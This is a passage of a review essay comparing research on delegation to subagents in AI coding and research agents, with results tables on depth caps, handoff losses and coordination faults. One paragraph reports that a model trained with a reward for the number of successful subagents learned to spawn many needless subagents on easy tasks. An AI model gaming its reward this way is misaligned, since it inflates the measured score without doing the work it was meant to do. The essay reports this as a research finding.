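In Rong He's formula, every layer loses information because each agent summarises the summaries it receives. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that this practice causes most of the loss in chains of handoffs, and that writing each summary from the original record removes that loss. The agents in that experiment had to work out what they passed on, so their task was more like an investigation than routine coding.

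*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets agents pass on the record itself. In its framework, JAZ, everything an agent sees, including its instructions and history, is also a variable in its programming environment. An agent can hand these variables to a subagent, which searches them with code. The subagent can access the complete history without reading all of it or relying on a summary.

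The researchers tested this on StuLife, a simulation of a student's semester with 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. Of the graded tasks, 207 depend on something the agent learned more than 50 tasks earlier. When an agent's context window was 70% full, the harness prompted it to hand all the remaining work to a subagent. All agents used GPT-5.4 nano. For comparison, the researchers also tested a version without the variables for instructions and history, so agents had to keep their own records and copy their instructions into each brief.

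| Method | Passed, tasks needing distant recall | Passed, all graded tasks | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| History passed by reference | 69.9% | 72.6% | $18.30 |
| Instructions copied into each brief | 32.0% | 60.0% | $13.10 |
| A new agent for every task, no memory | 24.8% | 52.5% | $4.40 |

In one run, an agent reached a final-exam question at recursion depth 70. Li and colleagues count the top-level agent as depth 1, so this is delegation depth 69. The question was about a fictional protocol taught in a lecture 497 tasks earlier. The agent searched the history for the protocol names in the question, found the lectures and answered correctly in its next turn.

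The comparison agents failed this question in all three runs. After dozens of handoffs, their copied instructions no longer included the requirement to keep a history or the warning that the exam covered fictional material. The agents answered from real-world knowledge without searching.

The complete history was still intact after 69 handoffs, so depth alone does not necessarily lose information. The experiment does not show that a deep tree of coding agents would work as well, because each agent handed everything to a single successor. No agent had to combine reports from several subagents or merge conflicting changes. The comparison also removed the instructions and the history together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

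A coding team can apply part of this method by keeping the user's specifications in a file and giving every subagent the file's path. In the nested password reset, the rate-limit subagent could then read the login rule in the user's own words, even if the request-protection subagent had left it out of the brief. The rate-limit subagent would still have to open the file, unless the rule is in one of the project instruction files that Claude Code usually gives to new subagents.

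### Weaker subagents

Subagents often run on cheaper models, so errors caused by a weaker model can be mistaken for losses caused by delegation. Wang and Mannby separated these two causes. For each of 180 fictional facts, they prepared a set of files containing the genuine record and at least one forgery. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it predated the record it claimed to correct and lacked a line that every genuine record had. They compared a main agent that read the files itself with one that relied on a subagent.

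In Claude Code, the main agent was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker subagent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers also built a simple harness and tested several pairs of models in it. The table shows how often the system accepted the forged answer in cases where it had answered correctly without the forgery.

| Harness and forgery | Main agent reads alone | Subagent with the same model | Weaker subagent | Weaker model reads alone |
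|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note by an archivist | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 22 of 180 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 136 of 180 |
| Codex, false note by an archivist | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 58 of 180 |
| Researchers' harness, repeated false claim | 0 of 540 | 11 of 540 | 553 of 900 | not reported |

Delegation added almost no errors when the subagents were equally strong, and it did no harm in either product when the store contained only genuine files. The weaker model accounts for most of the difference, but the main agent contributes to it. With the five forged documents, Opus 5 noticed the missing evidence of origin in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. Haiku mentioned it in its reports in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus accepted the forgery in 21 of those 96 runs despite the warning, and in 54 of the 84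 runs without it. With the archivist's note, reports that lacked the warning did not lead to significantly more errors.

These forgeries were designed to test careful reading, and the attack did not carry over to a code repository. Wang and Mannby suggest that an agent there can check a claim with one quick search, but they did not test this explanation. Their result is a good reason to use a strong model when a subagent's judgement is hard to check. It is less relevant to a subagent that only runs a test suite and returns the output.

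### Losses between equal models

Delegation can lose information even when the orchestrator and its subagents use the same model. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with an orchestrator and one layer of subagents on factual web searches. Each request asked for several independent facts, such as the release years of five books, which should suit delegation. The orchestrator could not search the web, and every subagent ran on the orchestrator's model.

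The researchers compared delegation with a single agent across 32 combinations of model, dataset and period. Delegation did worse in 21 of them when it was required and in 22 when it was optional. For facts older than the models' training data, required delegation matched the single agent at 77% accuracy. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and required delegation scored 66%. The delegated system was allowed more searches in total, so a shortage of searches does not explain the gap.

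Some of the errors began in the brief. A user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015, and a stronger subagent would have given the same answer.

Subagents also lost information when reporting back to the orchestrator. They did not always report that a website had blocked them, and the orchestrator sometimes sent another subagent to the same site. On items where a page was inaccessible, the single agent got 73% right, compared with 54% under required delegation. Stojanovska and colleagues then told subagents to report inaccessible pages. On questions about recent economic growth, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under required delegation from 35% to 44%, still far below the single agent's 89%. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 73% to 64%.

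The effect varied between models, and Qwen3-30B did better with required delegation in six of eight conditions. The tasks were also web searches in which the orchestrator could not inspect the evidence itself. A coding agent that can open the changed files and run the tests is better placed to notice a misdirected brief. All of these losses arose at delegation depth 1, so a cap that permits one layer would not have prevented them. Finding out whether further layers make them worse would require direct tests of the depth limit.

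### Stale context

A fork avoids an incomplete brief by copying the parent's whole conversation, but the copy can contain conclusions that the parent has since corrected. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how this affects subagents of different sizes.

In one task, a subagent must identify the highest spending category. The transactions show $70 for groceries and $115 for dining. The parent wrote an earlier note before the later dining entries arrived, so that note lists groceries as the highest. A corrected note lists dining. The subagent always has all the transactions, so it can work out the answer without either note.

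The researchers compared three handoffs: the transactions alone, the transactions with the correct note, and the transactions with the correct note and up to 32 copies of the outdated one. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With 32 outdated copies, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 19 percentage points lower than with the transactions alone. The smallest model showed no net change. The three largest scored 13 to 20 points higher because they used the correct note and ignored the outdated ones. The title's "danger band" is the range of model ability in which inheriting everything does more harm than good.

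The larger models were robust only because the correct note was present. When Hu and Ramachandran removed it and left 32 copies of the outdated one, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters followed the outdated note in 90% and 94% of cases, although the transactions still contradicted it. A parent agent that has noticed its mistake but not written down the correction could mislead even the larger models.

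The effect also appeared when a parent agent wrote the notes itself and a subagent inherited them. In that test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 43 points, while the two larger models showed no significant harm. With 32 outdated copies, sending only the correct note instead of everything raised average accuracy by 21 points on the synthetic tasks, and by 10 and 7 points on two established question-answering datasets. Those gains are an upper limit on what selection can achieve, because the researchers already knew which note was correct, whereas a real parent agent would have to work that out.

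All the models in this experiment are small compared with those in current coding products, and repeating an outdated conclusion 32 times is a severe condition. In a smaller test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the outdated notes did harm at the end of the inherited text but not at the beginning. For a fork in a coding session, a sensible precaution is to end the brief with the current decision, for example that the rate limiter must not run on the login page, especially if the conversation contains an earlier plan to put it there.

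## Experiments that change the depth limit

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) let subagents start their own subagents, and scores were lower than with flat delegation in all 14 comparisons. The tasks were research reports and everyday assistant jobs, so the result does not directly show how a depth cap affects software changes. A limited search found no experiment that varies the cap on coding tasks. Yuan and colleagues did test flat delegation on code, and they propose a reason why delegation helps with some tasks and harms others.

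### Bridge edges

Yuan and colleagues treat an agent's run as a graph. Each step, made up of what the agent saw and what it did, is a node. An arrow runs from step *i* to a later step *t* if

*Q*(full history) − *Q*(history without step *i*) > a fixed threshold,

where *Q* is the expected result of the agent's action at step *t*. In other words, the agent would do noticeably worse at step *t* if it had forgotten step *i*. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal splits the graph into two parts with no other connection between them, whichever way the arrows point.

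In the password-reset example, one agent's run might look like this:

```
                          ┌─► token expiry ─┐
                          ├─► rate limit ───┤
read authentication code ─┤                 ├─► run all tests
                          ├─► audit log ────┤
                          └─► login tests ──┘
```

None of these arrows is a bridge. Removing the arrow from the authentication code to the rate limit, for instance, would still leave the two connected through the final test run. By this criterion, one agent should build all four pieces, even though the user's request lists them separately.

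By contrast, the agent might search ten files to find out how the site sends email, and only the step that sends the reset link uses the answer. If the search doesn't depend on the authentication code, the arrow from the search to the sending step is a bridge, so a subagent could do the search and return one line.

Little information has to cross a bridge, but the work on either side can't always run in parallel. In a strict sequence, where each step uses only the step before it, every arrow is a bridge, yet the steps still have to run in order.

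Splitting a run at a bridge also reduces the amount of text that agents carry. Suppose a run has 20 steps of equal length. A single agent carries each step's text through all the later steps, which adds up to 190 units. Two agents with ten steps each carry 45 units each, plus 10 if the second agent needs one result from the first throughout its work, for a total of 100. Yuan and colleagues prove that a split at a bridge never increases this total. The proof assumes that someone knows the whole run in advance, and it leaves out context compression. It covers only the amount of text carried, not whether the divided work will be correct.

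### How SAIGE decides when to delegate

An agent in the middle of a task can't see the finished graph, so it has to predict where the bridges will be. Yuan and colleagues' method, SAIGE (Semantic-Aware Incremental Graph Evolution), does this by estimating after each step which later steps will need the result. If only one will, and cutting the link to that step would split the graph seen so far, SAIGE starts a subagent for the work beyond the link. Otherwise the same agent continues.

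The parent waits while its subagent works, so the design is meant to keep contexts smaller rather than finish tasks faster. If the subagent fails, the parent can try again. Each agent stores its result when it finishes, and other agents look it up when they need it, so a brief doesn't have to anticipate every dependency.

A wrong split can stall the work. One task in Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is to produce a version of the game Doom that runs on a supplied simulator of a MIPS processor. The simulator's memory layout determines the correct build settings. Yuan and colleagues describe a failure in which the split didn't account for this dependency. One agent changed build settings that weren't causing the problem while another kept rebuilding and testing, and neither could end the cycle.

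### Results with one layer of subagents

The main experiment capped delegation depth at 1 and the number of agents at four, including the main agent. All methods ran in Codex. Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and three generic multi-agent methods:

- TDAG creates an agent for each subtask and revises the remaining subtasks as results come in.
- DynTaskMAS runs a changing graph of subtasks in parallel.
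- Graph-of-Agents has agents refine one another's answers.

Two of the four benchmarks involve code. Terminal Bench 2.1 counts solved tasks. In NL2Repo, an agent rebuilds a Python library from one requirements document, and the result is run against the original library's tests. Deep Research Bench II grades research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay grades everyday tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Three generic methods | SAIGE |
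|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.71 | 67.47 to 71.49 | 75.50 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.11 | 69.07 to 73.09 | 75.10 |
| NL2Repo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.74 | 41.04 to 47.37 | 49.23 |
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.06 | 45.38 to 52.27 | 53.25 |
| Deep Research Bench II | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.49 | 48.40 to 54.43 | 55.23 |
| Deep Research Bench II | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.75 | 50.92 to 54.18 | 55.67 |
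| AgentIF-OneDay | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.57 | 52.67 to 65.85 | 71.80 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.25 | 62.83 to 67.18 | 74.36 |

On coding tasks, the generic methods did worse than a single agent in all 12 comparisons. SAIGE avoided most of that loss, but it beat the single agent only on NL2Repo with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by half a point. In the other three coding comparisons, it used more input tokens than the single agent.

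The gap between SAIGE and the single agent on Terminal Bench is also very small. The researchers ran each task three times, and the published percentages all fit a total of 249 attempts. If that total is right, the single agent succeeded 191 times with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE 188 times and the generic methods between 168 and 178 times. A difference of three attempts could easily be chance. The larger deficit of the generic methods is harder to dismiss, although Graph-of-Agents, the weakest of them on code, normally combines different models and here had to use copies of one.

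Delegation did much better on the other two benchmarks. SAIGE beat the single agent by about 3 to 4 points on research reports and by 12 to 18 points on everyday tasks. In low-scoring runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, multi-agent methods were more likely to deadlock on the coding benchmarks, while single agents were more likely to stop too early on research reports and everyday tasks.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to coding tasks having fewer bridges. This is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence. They counted bridges only for AgentIF-OneDay, which averages 2.82 per task. For code, they compared the dependencies between steps in one Terminal Bench run with those in one AgentIF-OneDay run. Many steps in the Terminal Bench run depended on much earlier ones, while most steps in the AgentIF-OneDay run needed only the previous step.

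In the AgentIF-OneDay runs, a method's score per token rose more clearly with precision (the share of its predicted bridges that were real) than with recall (the share of real bridges it found). An agent that is unsure whether a piece of work is separable should therefore probably do it itself instead of delegating it.

### Results with two and three layers

Yuan and colleagues varied the depth cap and the maximum number of agents together, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the two non-coding benchmarks. Each cell gives the score, then the input tokens in millions.

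| Benchmark | Maximum agents | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research Bench II | 2 | 51.18 (2,578) | – | – |
| | 3 | 54.95 (2,694) | 54.12 (2,744) | – |
| | 4 | 55.23 (2,745) | 54.88 (3,102) | 52.21 (2,993) |
| | 5 | 52.94 (3,913) | 52.07 (4,225) | 50.89 (4,502) |
| | 6 | 53.74 (6,312) | 48.94 (6,782) | 49.07 (6,590) |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 2 | 62.46 (165) | – | – |
| | 3 | 69.27 (172) | 67.85 (205) | – |
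| | 4 | 71.80 (185) | 66.39 (261) | 63.17 (272) |
| | 5 | 67.32 (239) | 58.33 (272) | 58.76 (270) |
| | 6 | 64.02 (352) | 60.16 (360) | 56.75 (371) |

Output tokens were far fewer, between 15 and 34 million on the research benchmark and between 2 and 4 million on everyday tasks.

Allowing a second layer lowered the score by 0.35 to 8.99 points. The largest drop is about 13% of the score, much smaller than the near-halving of findings per layer that Rong He estimated. The two measures aren't equivalent, and SAIGE's agents can look up stored results instead of relying only on summaries. When Yuan and colleagues turned that lookup off at depth 1, the four-agent score on AgentIF-OneDay fell to 66.22, about as far as it fell with a second layer.

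The number of agents affected token use more than depth did. Raising the maximum from four to six at depth 1 multiplied input tokens by 2.3 on research reports and by 1.9 on everyday tasks. Adding a second layer with four agents increased input tokens by 13% and 41%, respectively. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found some messages between agents contribute little to the task but still take up tokens in the recipient's input.

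These results support a cap of one layer for SAIGE on these tasks, but several features of the experiment limit what they show about depth in general:

- The trees were tiny. With four agents, the only way to reach depth 3 is a single chain in which each agent starts one other. The experiment says nothing about a tree of dozens of agents.
- The cap permits nesting without requiring it, and Yuan and colleagues do not report how many runs used the extra layers. The rise in tokens on AgentIF-OneDay suggests that some did.
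- They give no error ranges for these scores. At depth 1, the research score fell when the maximum rose from four agents to five and then rose slightly with six, so differences of less than a point mean little. The consistent direction across 14 comparisons is more persuasive than any one of them.
- They chose depth 1 and four agents as the default after pilot experiments, which may have favoured that setting.

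Of the five configurations tested, depth 1 with four agents gave the best balance of score and token use for both TDAG and DynTaskMAS.

Nested delegation still beat no delegation on everyday tasks, where the worst nested configuration scored 56.75 and the single agent scored 53.57. On research reports, the nested configurations with six agents scored below the single agent's 51.49. For software, where even one layer of delegation brought almost no gain, these results give little reason to expect that a second would help. This inference is based on the structure of the tasks, and a direct test could overturn it.

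### Agents that leave the extra depth unused

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) also found in *StateAct* that flat delegation scored best, but depth is unlikely to be the reason. StateAct is a harness for agents that operate desktop software. Its main agent works mostly through code and files and hands some subgoals to subagents, for example when a task requires clicking on the screen. The researchers tested it with Claude Opus 4.8 on 108 long tasks from OSWorld 2.0, giving partial credit for unfinished work.

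| Configuration | Average partial score |
|---|---|
| Flat delegation | 61.6% |
| Subagents may delegate, up to depth 2 | 57.6% |
| The agent may start copies of itself, each with its own final check | 57.9% |

Agents used the recursive option on only 7 of the 108 tasks and never nested it. Those seven tasks could produce the gap of about four points in the overall average only if each lost around 60 points. Yang and colleagues therefore say that the differences can't be attributed to depth. Ordinary variation between runs may explain them, or having the recursive option may have changed how agents behaved even when they didn't use it.

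Configurations that behaved almost identically still differed by four points, so small differences in other depth experiments may not be effects of depth. Several of the drops in Yuan and colleagues' results are smaller than four points, although the benchmarks differ and their variability may differ too.

Coding agents can be just as reluctant to delegate. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) enabled subagents in Codex and Claude Code for a task that involved building a server to run a language model, but neither agent started any. When the researchers required at least five subagent tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol used 18 subagents, which accounted for about two-thirds of its API cost. Much of their work never made it into the server. The experiment changed whether agents had to delegate, but it didn't vary depth. A test of the depth limit on coding tasks would have to record how often agents used each layer,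 or it might compare settings that made no difference to the work.

### Recursive Language Models at depth 2

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduced a way to handle inputs too long for a model's context window. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python environment. The model writes code to inspect the input and can call a language model on selected pieces. At depth 1, these calls go to an ordinary model that can't delegate. At depth 2, each call can start another model that has its own Python environment and can make further calls.

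*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) compared the two depths with a plain model on two benchmarks. S-NIAH requires the model to find a single fact hidden in a long text, and OOLONG requires it to classify and count almost every entry in a dataset.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| S-NIAH | Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
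| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

The second layer never improved the score, but Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 questions. DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% is therefore a difference of three questions, and Kimi's fall from 60% to 55% is a difference of one. Wang argues that the effects are large enough to be robust without significance tests. That is reasonable for the slowdown, but not for such small differences in accuracy.

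The apparent benefit of the first layer is doubtful too. Wang found that DeepSeek scored 0% on OOLONG because it wrote long explanations where the benchmark expected a short line, even though it had worked out the answers. The rise to 42.1% is therefore weak evidence that delegation improved the model's reasoning.

One of Wang's examples of harm from depth has a similar problem. When asked for "the special magic numbers for unknown" in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang takes this as a sign that deep recursion made the model lose track of the text. But the question itself may have been faulty, because "unknown" looks like a placeholder for something specific that the question should have named.

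The increase in time is much clearer. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds without delegation, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Its token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2. In Wang's logs, agents made one call after another to check answers they already had, so the extra time at depth 2 would not have shown up in token counts alone.

### Agents trained to delegate

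The models in these tests had to use nested delegation without special training for that harness. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models to delegate and got much better results. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good behaviour during training. The same model acts as the main agent and as every subagent, and each agent's reward is

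its own success + *λ* × the average success of the subagents it started.

The parameter *λ* sets how much extra reward successful delegation earns. Gandhi and colleagues set it to zero where the model already delegated enough. When they rewarded the number of successful subagents instead of the average, the model learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its overall success eventually collapsed.

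The experiments compared recursive agents with single agents that had also been trained. In TextCraft-Synth, an agent crafts items that may need several layers of other crafted items. In Oolong-Real, it answers questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and in DeepDive, it does web research. The reported times cover only tasks where both agents succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, where both scored above zero.

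| Task | Single agent's score | Recursive agent's score | Single agent's time | Recursive agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all | 73% | 96% | 35.7 s | 19.8 s |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |
| Oolong-Real | 20.3% | 32.0% | 12.6 s | 175.4 s |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s | 233.0 s |

The TextCraft-Synth figures are for agents with a context window large enough for a single agent to fit the whole task. Recursive agents were faster there because 83.9% of their subagent calls ran in parallel. On DeepDive, only 1.6% ran in parallel because each search depended on the one before, and the recursive agent took about 18 times as long as the single agent. On Oolong-Real, it took 14 times as long, mainly because it read the transcripts in pieces, while the single agent relied on quick text searches that were often wrong.

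The trained agents also chose different depths for different tasks. On Oolong-Real, almost all successful runs stopped at depth 1, although the limit was 2. One layer is enough to divide a transcript into chunks and read them. On TextCraft-Synth, agents went deeper on harder items and used up to ten layers, even though training had capped them at six.

On DeepDive, the average maximum depth was 2.9 for questions that both agents solved and 4 for those that only the recursive agent solved. Four was also the limit, so the recursive agent used every layer on the questions that only it solved. With a lower cap, it might have missed some of those answers. But hard questions may just lead to deeper searches, and a flat team might have solved them too. Gandhi and colleagues did not run the recursive agents under different caps, so their results don't show how much the layers after the first contributed.

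None of the three benchmarks involves changing software. On TextCraft-Synth, crafting an ingredient is a smaller version of the original task, and the environment can check each ingredient exactly. Gandhi and colleagues note that many real tasks instead divide into different kinds of work, such as implementation, debugging and verification. The models were also small (4 billion and 30 billion parameters). Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat untrained agents' failures as a permanent limit on nesting.

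### How deep agents go without a low cap

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for deep recursion. It examines which problems a model could solve in principle if its context is much smaller than the work involved. If the context grows polynomially with problem size, a model without recursion can solve only problems solvable in polynomial time. Recursion whose depth can grow with the problem extends this to problems that need exponential time. Recursion with a fixed number of layers is no more powerful than a single agent that manages its own context well, for example by summarising it.

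The theorem suggests that a fixed cap on depth excludes some very large problems that deep recursion could solve. Limits of one layer and three layers are both fixed caps, so the theorem gives no reason to choose three over one. It also doesn't predict how many mistakes real agents make at each layer, which is what matters for an ordinary software change.

Agents that can recurse freely usually go only a few levels deep. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) presents DOLORES, an agent that breaks a question into smaller questions and can call itself on each. Across 14,148 runs on question answering, web research and long documents, the average maximum recursion depth was 2.88. The count may include the top-level agent, in which case the average delegation depth would be 1.88. Only 12 runs went beyond depth 10, and all of them finished.

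DOLORES beat the other methods in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but it used 12.9 times as many tokens on average. Its scores fell by 70% on average without worked examples of how to divide each kind of task. The experiments did not vary its maximum depth, so they don't show how much the deeper layers contributed.

The paper recommends a depth cap of about 10 for practical use because it would stop rare runaway cases and fewer than one run in a thousand would reach it. Claude Code's default of three layers could interfere with many more runs of an agent like DOLORES, and no result in the paper shows whether those runs would get better or worse.

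## One agent compared with one layer of subagents on coding tasks

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* tested the built-in delegation features of three leading coding agents. When allowed to start subagents, two of the agents solved fewer tasks and the third solved slightly more. CAID, a research system that gives each subagent its own copy of the code and requires tests before a merge, scored higher than a single agent in all six of its comparisons. Delegation nearly always cost more in both studies and rarely saved time.

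### Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with subagents on and off

Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Each agent attempted 354 tasks once with subagents available and once without. The model, prompt, environment and time limit stayed the same in both conditions. The 2,124 runs would cost $20,780 at standard API prices.

A hundred tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes one reported issue in an existing repository, usually with a small patch. The other four benchmarks require far more code. One is NL2Repo, which Yuan and colleagues also used. In RepoZero, an agent rewrites a Python package in JavaScript or a C interface in Rust. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a command-line program from the documentation and a copy of the program it can run but not read. LoopsBench consists of long series of development steps that depend on one another.

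Each cell below gives the number of tasks solved without subagents, then with them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71 → 71 | 83 → 59 | 77 → 59 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 60 → 61 | 64 → 40 | 56 → 58 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 9 → 15 | 15 → 17 | 15 → 12 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 6 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 7 → 7 |
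| All | 354 | 146 → 154 | 164 → 122 | 155 → 136 |

The overall losses for Claude Code and Kimi Code are statistically significant, but Codex's gain of eight tasks is not. With subagents, Codex used 3.3 times as many tokens, Kimi Code 2.4 times and Claude Code 1.4 times. Codex's token use per solved task rose from 7.7 million to 24.1 million.

Parallel work did not make the agents faster on average either. Mean running time rose with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Among the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without subagents, the run with subagents finished sooner in 102, and at least 20% sooner in only 46.

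Subagents helped more on larger tasks. Averaged over the three agents, adding subagents lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 points on RepoZero, left it level on NL2Repo, and raised it by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and 4.3 points on LoopsBench. Those benchmarks are listed from least to most code required. The trend is suggestive, but it is based on four benchmarks, and almost all of the ProgramBench gain came from Codex. Claude Code and Kimi Code passed under 2% of the ProgramBench tests with or without subagents. Their ProgramBench runs averaged 39 to 40 minutes, about the time limit in the one run on that benchmark that the researchers describe in full, so they probably ran out of time in both cases.

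The smaller differences could also be due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once per condition. Codex solved 71 SWE-bench tasks in both conditions, but nine of the tasks it solved in each condition were ones it failed in the other. The researchers take such cases as a sign that delegation can extend what an agent can solve. However, two runs of the same single agent would also differ on some tasks, and repeated runs would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

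Codex allowed nested delegation, and the records show that some subagents had subagents of their own. In one NL2Repo task, a nested subagent found the correct naming rule for the headers of a CSV file, and the delegated run passed every test while the single agent failed. The results therefore compare a single agent with delegation as the products offer it, whatever its depth, and not strictly one layer of subagents with none.

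Agents started more subagents on harder tasks. Across all benchmarks, the average rose from 6.69 on easy tasks to 15.84 on hard ones. On LoopsBench alone, it rose from about 16 to about 68.

### How delegated runs went wrong

Kimi Code had a sensible plan for rebuilding seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, but ran out of time at the 40-minute limit. The main agent first wrote the code shared by all the commands. After 17.5 minutes, it assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, each with its own source files and instructions to compare its output with the original program's. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they could run for two hours. When time ran out, two subagents had reported back and the other 18 stopped unfinished. The main agent never got to integrate the work and run the final tests as planned. The program compiled, but some commands were missing, and it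 passed 92 of 440 tests.

Annotators read all 1,062 runs with subagents and compared each one with the matching run without subagents. They found 804 coordination faults, of four kinds, in 650 of the runs with subagents.

| Kind of fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and environment | 33.2% | Two subagents used the same temporary folder, and one replaced the other's test data. |
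| Managing subagents after launch | 29.0% | The main agent on seqtk waited past its own deadline. |
| Dividing the work | 28.5% | Five subagents received parts of a library, but nobody received its core module. |
| Passing on context | 9.3% | One subagent returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". |

Lost information, the main concern in Rong He's model of delegation, makes up only a small part of this list. The annotators found 23 incomplete briefs and one handoff that lost information. Such losses may be harder to notice than an overwritten file, so the true number could be higher. The shares describe coordination faults rather than causes of failure, since some runs with a fault passed every test.

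Time limits contributed to many of the faults. In 154 cases, time spent on too many subagents left too little for critical work, and in another 128 a subagent stopped before finishing. Longer limits might have prevented some of these faults, at a higher cost.

The three products also delegate differently. Codex starts subagents one at a time and keeps working while they run. Kimi Code launches a batch of subagents and waits for all of them to finish. Claude Code ran in its "ultracode" mode, in which the main agent writes a script that launches subagents in stages. Those stages often continued until the end of the run. Claude Code's loss of 42 tasks is therefore evidence about that mode, and ordinary use with one or two subagents could give different results.

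The researchers also studied 131 pairs of runs in which subagents helped. Some runs benefited from a clear division of labour. When Kimi Code rebuilt the text-extraction library justext, its main agent wrote the core algorithm while eight subagents handled packaging and checks, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds. Others benefited from a second attempt. In a ProgramBench task called Halite, Codex's main agent and a subagent each built a version, and the main agent combined the better parts. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single agent's program did not build. Subagents also caught mistakes. For instance, one worked out a mathematical detail that the main agent needed to complete a set of security exercises.

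### How CAID delegates

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) designed CAID around tools that human programmers use to avoid overwriting each other's work. A main agent (the manager) divides the task among subagents (the engineers), which do not delegate further, so the depth is 1.

1. The manager inspects the repository and builds a dependency graph. For a Python library, it reads the import statements and checks which files each test uses.
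2. It puts the repository into a runnable state, adds empty functions where code is missing, and commits this as the common starting point.
3. It assigns only units of work that are ready. If *C* is the set of units already merged into the main branch, a unit is ready when every unit it depends on is in *C*. Files that depend heavily on each other go to the same engineer.
4. Each engineer works in a separate git worktree, a working copy of the repository with its own branch. The brief names the file and the functions to write and explains the expected behaviour.
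5. The engineer runs the tests that use the changed files and fixes any failure before it commits.
6. The manager merges the branch. If the change conflicts with the main branch, the engineer who wrote it fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again.
7. The manager updates the graph and gives the free engineer another unit that is ready.

CAID divides work by file and function, not by specification. In the password-reset example, all four specifications depend on the same authentication code, so CAID's third step would probably assign most or all of them to one engineer.

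Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent in the same harness. PaperBench tasks require writing code that reproduces a research paper, and a language model graded the code. Commit0-Lite tasks require writing a Python library that passes a given set of tests. CAID had two engineers on PaperBench and four on Commit0-Lite. The last two columns compare CAID's time and cost with the single agent's.

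| Benchmark | Model | One agent | CAID | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 1.2× | 2.4× |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 2.3× | 4.3× |
| Commit0-Lite | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| Commit0-Lite | GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 1.6× | 2.9× |

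The paper's headline gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points both come from MiniMax 2.5. The other two models gained about 4 to 7 points. CAID took longer than a single agent in every comparison, even though its engineer agents worked in parallel, because merges happen one after another and communication and testing add time.

Geng and Neubig advise using CAID from the start on long tasks instead of trying a single agent first. Running both with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PaperBench raised the score only from 63.3% to 66.8%, while the time nearly doubled. But they count the full time of both methods for every task. A user who has tests can stop when the single agent passes them and run CAID only on the remaining tasks, so the advice is weaker where success is easy to check.

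### Which parts of CAID helped

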